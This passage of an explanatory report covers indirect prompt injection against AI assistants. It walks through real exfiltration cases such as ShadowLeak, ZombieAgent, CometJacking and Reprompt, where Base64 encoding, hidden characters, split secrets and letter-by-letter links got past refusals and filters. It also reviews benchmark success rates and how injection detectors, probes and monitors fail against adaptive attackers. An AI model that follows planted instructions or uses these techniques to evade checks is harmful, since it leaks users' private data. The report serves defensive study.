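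`14:02:11 GET /logo.png?v=aGFybG93LWNlaWxpbmctNDE`

Anyone can decode the string with a free tool, because Base64 has no secret key. The string is still hard to spot because web addresses often contain similar ones, such as session numbers and tracking codes. Someone scrolling through thousands of requests has no reason to stop at this one, and a search for "Harlow" will not find it.

Encoding can also get data past the AI product's own checks. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which at first refused to put an employee's name and address in a URL. The researchers then had the planted email ask for the data in Base64, on the pretext of keeping it secure. After that, the attack worked every time in Radware's tests, but only half the time in what appears to be OpenAI's account of it. Radware believes the model encoded the data before passing the request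 to the software that opens pages, which received only a string that looked meaningless. This is plausible, but Radware inferred it from outside OpenAI's systems.

The request in ShadowLeak also came from OpenAI's servers, not the victim's computer, so a company inspecting all the traffic on its own network would have had no record of it, encoded or not. The same is true of the final request in SearchLeak, which came from Bing.

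Attackers can disguise stolen data in many ways besides Base64. The test scenarios in *MIRAGE* (2026) include simple letter substitution, paraphrase, chains of synonyms and acrostics, in which the first letters of ordinary words or lines spell out the secret. In some scenarios the attacker has the model encode the data with a tool that runs code. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an exploit, which its author reported to Microsoft in early 2024, that hid stolen data in characters the screen does not display, so the user saw an ordinary link. Microsoft has since stopped its products from generating certain untrusted links.

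Splitting the secret across several requests defeats a filter that examines one request at a time. If the model sends "harl", "ow-c" and so on in separate numbered requests, no single request contains the full name or price. A person reading the log would have to notice that the requests belong together, put them in order and join the pieces. The attacker's server can do this automatically because it is set up to receive numbered pieces.

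Splitting the secret makes the attack less reliable, since the model has to keep track of the pieces over several tool calls. In tests by Lan and colleagues, requests reached the attacker's server in 238 of 240 runs when the page asked for the whole secret and in 185 of 240 when it asked for four pieces. The second figure counts runs with any request, so it doesn't show how often the attacker could have rebuilt the secret. The paper's figures for partial leaks don't show this either, because they are inconsistent with its own definition. The share of split runs with a leak falls from 26.3% for the first request to 15.8% for the first three, but under that definition it could only stay the same or rise.

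Splitting can go as far as sending one character at a time, which can also get around rules that forbid a model to write its own web addresses. The attacker supplies a ready-made link for every letter, and the model opens the links in the order that spells out the data. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes such an attack on ChatGPT, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had similarly used a website of nested links to get Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer letter by letter. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it has since closed that route.

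## How often do these attacks succeed against current models?

An attack on an assistant like Dana's fails if the model ignores the planted text, as the most resistant models of 2026 usually do. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the company's pre-release tests of the model, including a benchmark of indirect prompt injections built by the security company Gray Swan and several partners. On that benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time.

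Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in tasks where it operated a graphical interface.

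### How testers count a success

The simplest measure is the attack success rate per attempt, where an attempt is one run of one planted text in one scenario. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds matters more to an attacker who can keep trying, such as a stranger who can email Dana every day. Testers also count the scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. That count never falls as attempts are added, so eight breached scenarios after 200 attempts each is a better result for the model than eight after ten each.

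The attacks may be fixed or adaptive. A fixed set makes models easy to compare because they all face the same texts, but a developer can train a model on the patterns in the set. Many of these sets are also now too easy for the leading models. Anthropic has retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security". An adaptive attacker can keep revising the text, so the result also depends on the attacker's skill and patience.

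The meaning of a success rate also depends on whether the test includes the safeguards that a product adds around the model. A test without them shows what a developer gets by connecting the bare model to a mailbox, while a test that includes them describes one company's product with particular settings switched on.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan was founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and runs public contests in which people try to break AI systems. It built the indirect prompt injection benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers, including Anthropic. Contestants attacked leading models in 28 scenarios involving coding, operating a computer and using tools. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models, or about 40 per scenario.

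The benchmark is harder than a random sample of injections because every attack in it had already succeeded against at least one target. But the attacks are fixed and date from the first quarter of 2026, so contestants did not design them for Opus 5. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
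| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran these tests itself, on a benchmark it helped build. But it tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. It also warns against comparing these figures with its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the contestants had attacked that model directly.

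In OpenAI's own tests of the three versions of GPT-5.6, indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Sol's rate is close to its 3.1% for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark. Luna was the most resistant of the three in OpenAI's tests but by far the least resistant in Anthropic's. The two companies used different attacks, and the ranking of models can evidently change with the attacks. In OpenAI's tests, direct attacks typed into the chat succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time.

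These figures do not measure data theft alone. The benchmark's attackers had several kinds of goal, including taking private data, destroying data, compromising a system and causing unintended payments. Anthropic reports one combined rate and does not give the share of scenarios with each goal. Resistance can vary with the goal, as it did for GPT-5 in the tests by Chen and colleagues, so a model that refuses to make a payment might still forward an email.

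### What repeated attempts add

If attempts succeeded independently, each with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For Opus 4.8, *p* was 0.5%, so at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.995¹⁵ = 7.2% of the time, but the measured figure was 5.5%. For other models, the gap between the predicted and measured rates widens as the single-attempt rate or the number of attempts grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Opus 4.5, which come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

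| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

Rounding explains little of this. Even if the true single-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 was as low as 0.45%, the expected figure for 15 attempts would be 6.5%. The likely reason is that successes cluster in the scenarios where a model is weak. The first few attempts succeed there, so later ones add nothing to the count. In the other scenarios, all 15 attempts fail.

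Opus 5's two figures, 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, are close to what one weak scenario would produce. If the model resisted every attack in 27 of the 28 scenarios, attempts in the last one would have to succeed 5.6% of the time to give the overall rate of 0.2%. At least one of 15 attempts there would then succeed about 58% of the time, which averages to 2.1% across all 28 scenarios. Other patterns would fit too, and Anthropic does not publish results for each scenario.

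Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser shows the clustering directly. The attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Without safeguards, 3.7% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, or about 48 out of 1,290. All of these successes were in 11 environments, where more than four in ten attempts succeeded. For Opus 4.8, the successes were in 81 environments, where about half the attempts succeeded.

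An average success rate therefore describes almost no one's actual risk, because most tasks would withstand a patient attacker and a few would fail almost immediately. A company that uses an assistant for one task all day needs to know which kind of task it has, and it can't learn that from the average.

Clustering also affects attacks on many people at once. Anthropic points out that one planted text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 100,000 assistants read a planted text and 0.2% followed its instructions, the attacker would succeed 200 times. But if the assistants all run the same model and read the same text, the attack is closer to one attempt repeated than to 100,000 separate attempts. The text might fail nearly everywhere, or it might be one of the few that work and succeed thousands of times.

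### Browsers, code and desktops

Anthropic also tested its models against adaptive attackers in coding, computer use (where the model operates a graphical screen) and web browsing. For coding and computer use, it used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to improve its attacks, with 200 attempts in each scenario. Shade had practised on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier models, and it optimised its attacks directly against the 14 computer-use test cases. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers (people hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it) in environments that the models had never seen in training. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent was certain to see the planted text, and a program checked whether each attack had succeeded.

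The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting, first without safeguards and then with them.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, then 2.09% | 7.14%, then 5.11% | 31.5%, then 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, then 0.18% | 0.54%, then 0.25% | 3.70%, then 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, then 0.09% | 2.25%, then 1.46% | 0.93%, then 0% |
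| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, then 0.41% | 0.82%, then 0.46% | 29.7%, then 0% |

In coding and computer use, the safeguards were detectors that check what the model reads. The browser figures are for auto mode, a setting that adds a second check on the actions the model tries to take. The largest drop in the table was for Opus 4.8 in the browser, from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. The safeguards did much less for the same model in computer use, where attacks succeeded in seven of the 14 scenarios without them and eight with them.

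Neither browser figure fits every user. The test ran the models in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which always has the detectors on, so the 31.5% rate doesn't apply to Cowork customers. But a customer who leaves auto mode off is protected only by the detectors, and Anthropic gives no browser result for that case. A developer who builds an email assistant on the model without these safeguards, as Dana's supplier might, should look at the first figure in each pair.

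A model's resistance also varies by task, so no single number can summarize it. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four in the browser and in coding, but attacks against it in computer use succeeded about four times as often as those against Opus 5. Mythos 5 did well in coding and computer use but nearly as badly as Opus 4.8 in the browser. Letting a model reason before it acts can raise or lower its resistance. With reasoning switched off, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser.

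Some of the smaller differences are due to chance. With the safeguards on, a slightly smaller share of coding attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, but attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios instead of eight. Anthropic attributes a similar variation in Opus 5's computer-use results to one additional success among 2,800 attempts.

Success rates from different system cards do not form a trend. In February, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed every time, but in May the success rate against the newer Opus 4.8 was 7.03%. In browser tests, Anthropic reported a success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards and later 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The earlier browser test used an automated attacker that combined known techniques, while the later one used professional red-teamers. Opus 4.8 may be weaker in some respects than earlier models, but a stronger attacker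 would also raise the success rate. Comparisons within one card avoid this problem, and they show a large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in all three settings.

Computer use may be the exception to the caution about trends, since it repeatedly appears as a weak point. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 on a graphical system succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, equivalent to 11 and eight of 14 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of its 14 scenarios, with or without safeguards. The Haiku 5.5 results show that the weakness persists in smaller models.

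### How much does a zero prove?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats the zero in the browser column as a possible turning point. The result is strong because the attackers were skilled and the agent always saw their text, but it comes from only 129 environments. If these were a random sample of browsing tasks, finding no breach would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 2.3% of such tasks being vulnerable. The 1,290 attempts don't lower that figure much, since attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together. Anthropic's zero is also for its own products with auto mode on, and Opus 5 on its own was still vulnerable in 11 of those environments.

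A low rate can also mean that the attacks were too weak. PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services, tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attackers who aim to steal data, install ransomware or manipulate systems. Its *FrontierBreach* describes the company's benchmark as the only one known to achieve any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable, and developers have the opposite interest. Still, if the description is right, the other benchmarks alone would have made Gemini 4 Carbon look immune.

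Tests that neither a model's developer nor its customers pay for are becoming easier to find. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI hazards that includes indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan funds these public tests itself, controls what it publishes and lets others reuse the results. It also runs private evaluations for AI companies and has published a conflict-of-interest policy.

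### From the benchmark to the live web

Benchmarks measure how often attacks succeed once a competent attacker's text has reached the model. On the open web, most planted texts may be less skilfully written, and many never reach an agent with anything worth stealing. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive because the attacker can optimise against the exact scenario and try many times. It argues that real attackers usually do not know how the target is set up and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

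That argument holds for a stranger who writes to Dana without knowing what software she uses. It is weaker for a popular product, because an attacker can subscribe to the same assistant, fill a mailbox with invented emails and test attacks privately until one works. The victim then receives only the version that worked, so the attack may succeed on the first attempt that anyone could detect. For a well-prepared attacker, the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts is a better guide than the chance of succeeding in one, even if the attacker contacts each victim only once.

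In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported finding planted instructions on real websites. Google and the security company Forcepoint reported the same in April. These findings confirm that people are attempting attacks, but they don't provide a success rate to compare with a figure like 2.0%. Calculating one would require knowing how many agents read each page, which models they used and what they did next. The companies that run the agents hold most of that information.

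The lack of known victims of flaws such as EchoLeak also does not settle how often these attacks succeed. Tests by Lan and colleagues showed that an agent's reply can look harmless while the agent leaks a secret, so a user who lost data this way would usually have no reason to report it.

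## How much do detectors catch, and what gets past them?

Detectors account for part of the drop in attack success that Anthropic recorded when it switched on its safeguards. A detector is a program or model that judges whether text, a model's internal state or an action shows prompt injection. Developers can add one to an existing product without retraining the model or removing any of its tools. The attacks a detector can catch depend first on which of these inputs it reads.

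| What the detector reads | How it works | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | A small classifier scores each email, web page or tool result before it enters the context | Usually the user's request |
| The model's internal activations | A probe reads the numbers the model computes while it processes the text | Any use to a developer who cannot inspect the model |
| The proposed action | A second model compares each tool call with what the user asked for | A signal when the harm is only a misleading answer |
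| Outgoing data | A filter looks for private material in a reply, link or request | The ability to recognise material in an unexpected form |
| The finished session | A classifier or model scores the record of everything the agent did | Any chance to stop the attack |

Suppose a stranger's email tells Dana's assistant to send her supplier prices to an outside address. A text classifier could flag the email when the mailbox search returns it, and a probe could flag the assistant's internal state just after the assistant reads it. Before the assistant sends the message, an action check could compare it with Dana's question about unanswered suppliers, and an outgoing filter could find the prices in it. A review that evening could alert an administrator, but by then the stranger would have the prices.

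The developer also has to decide what the software does when a detector flags text. It can drop the text, stop and ask a person, or run a slower and more expensive check. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes classifiers that scan all untrusted content entering the context and adjust Claude's behaviour when they find an attack. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic also runs probes on tool results in many of its products.

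### One attack in 10,000

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary email and web pages, which makes a detector with good test scores much less useful than it sounds. If one in 10,000 tool results is malicious, a detector with a recall of 95% (it flags 95% of malicious items) and a false positive rate of 1% (it flags 1% of harmless items) will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it catches, and will still miss one attack in 20.

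The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. If π is the share of items that are malicious, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The share of alarms that are real is 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or 0.94%. Perfect recall would raise it only to about 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless results.

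False alarms also add up within a single task. If an assistant reads 20 tool results to answer one question, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, then 18% of questions will trigger at least one. A product that stopped at every alarm would leave that share of Dana's questions unanswered even with no attacker involved.

Nobody knows the attack rate for most products. Kale and Vishwanath assume 1% in their cost estimates, which they say is higher than published estimates for web pages and close to a published estimate for job applicants' CVs. At that rate, about half of this detector's alarms would be for real attacks. It could be useful to a recruiter screening CVs but a nuisance in an ordinary mailbox if attacks are rarer there.

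### Detectors tested on what agents read

Developers usually choose a text classifier by its score on a public benchmark. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) checked whether those scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. It tested fifteen detectors and two general language models, which saw the user's request alongside each tool result they judged.

Liu needed tool results that were certain to be harmless. Two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench (a simulated customer service desk for a shop and an airline), come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the results. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, repeated the calls, and labelled any result that differed from the clean one as malicious. The study also used BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers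 with attacks inserted.

The table's first two columns of figures use each detector's standard threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. The last three use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless items in that benchmark. Liu set that threshold using the test items themselves, which favours the detectors.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
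|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. It gave its highest possible score to a harmless message confirming a password change, so a product that drops flagged results would have failed that task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of ordinary emails, but 66.9% of τ-bench's harmless results, which are database records rather than prose. A detector's false positive rate on one agent benchmark, however, predicted its rate on the other. A developer can therefore learn a good deal by running a detector on the agent's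 own harmless traffic, which requires no attacks.

Liu traced the uneven results to training data. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 items from BIPIA, along with the surrounding emails and tables. It also contains most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the planted attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those it had not, so training on the wording gave it no advantage when the text appeared inside a product record. Liu found no attack text from the three benchmarks in Horizon-Labs's training data, but its makers trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions.

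Apart from PIGuard, which had trained on similar examples, no method caught more than 39% of attacks that ask the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. Missing these attacks may matter less for theft, because sending data out is an action like those in AgentDojo's attacks. Horizon-Labs also wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless results on τ-bench. Liu used only fixed attacks, so the detection rates are upper limits for an attacker who adapts.

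### What a probe learns

A probe takes little compute to run because the model has already computed the probe's inputs. Published probes for prompt injection have an AUROC close to 1. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Kale and Vishwanath found that a classifier could get almost the same score without using the text or the model. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 from seven numbers, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool result. In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other moments of the same attacked conversations, so the attacks stand out by arriving at typical points and making tool results longer. A probe can learn those patterns instead of the injection.

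To find out what real probes had learned, the researchers ran agents on six open models through AgentDojo's tasks, about 23,000 runs per model. For each attack they built a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task with no injection, and a look-alike, in which a harmless notice appeared in the attack's formatting. With the standard threshold, ordinary probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes. They also flagged 90% of harmless instructions meant for people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Such instructions are common in office email.

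Adding clean twins and look-alikes to the training data cut false alarms to 17% on clean twins, 11% on look-alikes and 33% on instructions to people. With a threshold set to flag 1% of normal results, the retrained probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, against 79% for the ordinary probes. Most of that gain came from a better classifier, which reached 91% with the old training data.

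The improvement was weaker in applications that the probes had not been trained on. False alarms stayed low there, but at the standard threshold the retrained probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the ordinary probes. A simple word-counting classifier also benefited from the new examples, but its threshold worked poorly in new applications, where it stopped 38% of otherwise successful attacks, compared with 82% for the retrained probes. These results come from one benchmark with fixed attacks, and the researchers did not test an attacker who knows about the probe.

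A second October 2026 study, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), compared five methods on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, to find which internal signal is worth reading. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout. Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, used another language model to judge whether each attack had changed the reply. They then measured how well each method separated successful and failed attacks from harmless prompts.

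| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield, trained to tell clean from injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker, which measures whether attention moves from the user's instruction to the outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield did best on the attacks that failed, possibly because an obvious injection produces a strong internal signal and is also easy for the model to refuse. Attention Tracker did best on the attacks that worked, perhaps because a model has to draw on the outside text to obey it. PIShield's signal would be more useful to a company that wants to know who is probing its systems, and Attention Tracker's to one that wants to stop thefts.

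The evidence is preliminary. The researchers adapted the methods to fit a common test, and they replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, so the successful and failed attacks may differ in wording as well as outcome. AUROC also doesn't indicate where to set the threshold, which matters a great deal for Attention Tracker, as a fixed-threshold test described later shows.

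### Rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

For detectors that read finished sessions, the base-rate problem takes up staff time, because each alarm sends a session to an analyst. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sessions, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

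Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, and on recorded AgentDojo runs. One was a simple statistical model based on counts of the tools the agent called and on features such as the length of tool results. Its AUROC was 0.879, but when 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At that rate, an analyst checking 1,000 sessions would receive 203 alerts, of which about 15 would be real. Precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks.

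New tools also made two of the detectors less accurate. The researchers simulated new tools by hiding some tool names at test time. With every name visible, a neural network that reads the sequence of calls had an AUROC of 0.936, against 0.879 for a simple model. With every name hidden, the neural network fell to 0.674 and the simple model to 0.787. An even simpler detector that ignores tool names stayed at 0.830 throughout, and outperformed the simple model once about half the tools were new. Randomly hiding some tool names while training the neural network largely fixed the problem.

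Every detector trained on AgentDrift fell to chance level on AgentDojo, a different benchmark, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. This is probably because the detectors had learned how each data set was made. For example, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of AgentDojo's compromised sessions and in none of the harmless ones. Several detectors also relied on the length of tool results, which an attacker controls. When the researchers lengthened the malicious results, the simple model's recall dropped from 77.1% to 3.3%. They did not check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled an agent.

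AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did carry over. It prompts a language model with the user's request and the agent's actions to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It does not read the tool results, so the attacker's text never reaches it directly. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 when it ran on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On Claude, it flagged only 6.3% of the attacks that the agent had resisted.

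The detector's alerts were still mostly false. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 9.6% of its alerts on AgentDojo would have been real with Llama, and 32% with Claude. On AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions, so only 5.4% of its alerts would have been real at the same attack rate. A company would have to measure how often the detector flags its own harmless sessions before deciding how many analysts it needs.

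### Attackers who adapt

All the results above come from fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks using adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to get past each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

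Four of the defences were text classifiers. An automated search got past Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor in more than 90% of cases, and past PIGuard in 71%. Many of the successful texts contained no obvious sign of an attack, so a stricter threshold would also have flagged a lot of harmless text. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks.

Two more defences looked for a change in the model's behaviour. DataSentinel gives a model a small secret to repeat while it reads the suspect text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign that the model is following instructions in the text. The researchers bypassed it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% when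 the attacker did.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that an outsider would rarely have. Their automated search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt and had no tight limit on computing power. With less help, participants in an online contest with more than 500 entrants collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%.

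*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) later tested a much weaker attacker, Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. It rewrote each attack in ten styles and then revised the ones that failed. The target was the same model, working through 13 sets of questions, summaries and other reading tasks. The attacker tried to insert phishing links, advertising or false error messages, so the figures do not measure data theft. The last column gives the average task score with no attack.

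| Detector | Success of a standard fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Task score with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 25% | 92% | 66% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% | 15% |

Attention Tracker held up against the attacks only because it blocked nearly everything, and its task score was at or close to zero on eight of the 13 data sets. Gupta and Tembey found its signal the most informative about successful attacks, but it was useless in this test with its standard settings, because a signal can rank inputs well without having a workable threshold.

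Output filters have done better in one adaptive test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI agent that made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups, revising the attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result applies when the developer knows which secrets to look for. A mailbox is harder to protect because almost anything in it could be private.

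### Two gaps in checks on real products

A filter on outgoing data also has to recognise the data. In October 2025, the security company LayerX described CometJacking, an attack on Perplexity's AI web browser, Comet. Clicking one prepared link made the browser's assistant follow the attacker's instructions. The assistant already had authorised access to the user's email and calendar, so the attacker needed no password. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Perplexity had a check meant to stop private data from leaving, but that encoding the data in Base64 got past it. Radware used the same encoding against ChatGPT.

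LayerX's *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* states that the attack could take any sensitive data already exposed in the browser, such as an email the user had asked Comet to rewrite. Perplexity considered the flaw no security risk, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn of “CometJacking” Vulnerability in Perplexity’s AI Browser*. It is unclear whether the company has since changed the check.

Protection can also fail after the first request. Varonis' *Reprompt* (January 2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for individuals, in which the victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Beauceron Security's *One click is all it takes* describes an attack that bypassed the security controls after an initial prompt, which suggests that the controls applied only to the first request. The attacker could then keep collecting data. Microsoft patched the flaw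 the same month, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

SearchLeak used a similar gap on the reply side, so a check has to cover replies the assistant is still writing as well as later requests.

### Spotting a lie without the background

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that any filter on incoming text has limits. It wrote that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. Some companies place an "AI firewall" in front of an agent to separate attacks from ordinary content, but OpenAI says these systems usually miss fully developed attacks. Judging a persuasive message becomes as hard as detecting a lie, and the firewall often lacks the context to do it.

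Suppose an email tells Dana's assistant that the finance director has approved sending this quarter's prices to a new auditor. A classifier that reads only the email can't tell whether it is honest or fraudulent, because the words would be the same whether or not the director had approved it. A larger classifier would have the same problem.

Geng and colleagues planted false facts, with no instructions, in documents that a model used to answer questions. The model gave the false answer 81% of the time, both with no defence and with PIGuard. Prompt Guard reduced that to 74% and DataSentinel to 44%. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier in much the same way, with wording that seemed meant for the employee and not for Copilot.

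Theft gives a detector more evidence than a false fact does, because data has to move. An action check can test whether Dana requested an email to an auditor without deciding whether the story is true. But even when given the user's request, Liu's two language models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifier. Results also depend on the question put to the detector, which is why Rahman and Kim treated their judge's perfect score as an upper bound.

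The argument is therefore strongest against filters that read a message without its context. OpenAI concludes that developers should design agents so that a successful deception can do only limited damage.

### When a defence throws away too much

If software deletes flagged text, a false alarm can remove information the user needs as well as waste an analyst's time. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, June 2026) measured this kind of loss. The four defences it tested change the model, by training or by added tokens, so that it resists instructions in data. They are not detectors, but they involve the same tradeoff as a detector that drops text, because an email saying "please forward this to accounts" is an instruction and may also be what the user needs to know about.

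Most tests don't distinguish a model that correctly treats an injected sentence as content from one that ignores it, since neither obeys it. Hermon and colleagues wrote 1,168 examples that show the difference. In one, the user asks for a list of the universities in a text, and the injected sentence is a question about another university. A model that answers the question has obeyed the injection, one that adds the university to its list has treated the sentence as content, and one that leaves the university out has ignored the sentence.

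The tests covered 48 combinations of model, defence and setting. Security is the share of cases in which the model did not obey the injected instruction, and fidelity is the share in which it did not discard the text. No combination scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence had 96.5% fidelity and 47.8% security. SecAlign raised security to 99.3% on two Llama models, but fidelity fell to 71.0% on one and 73.9% on the other. Commercial models fell in between on security. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity.

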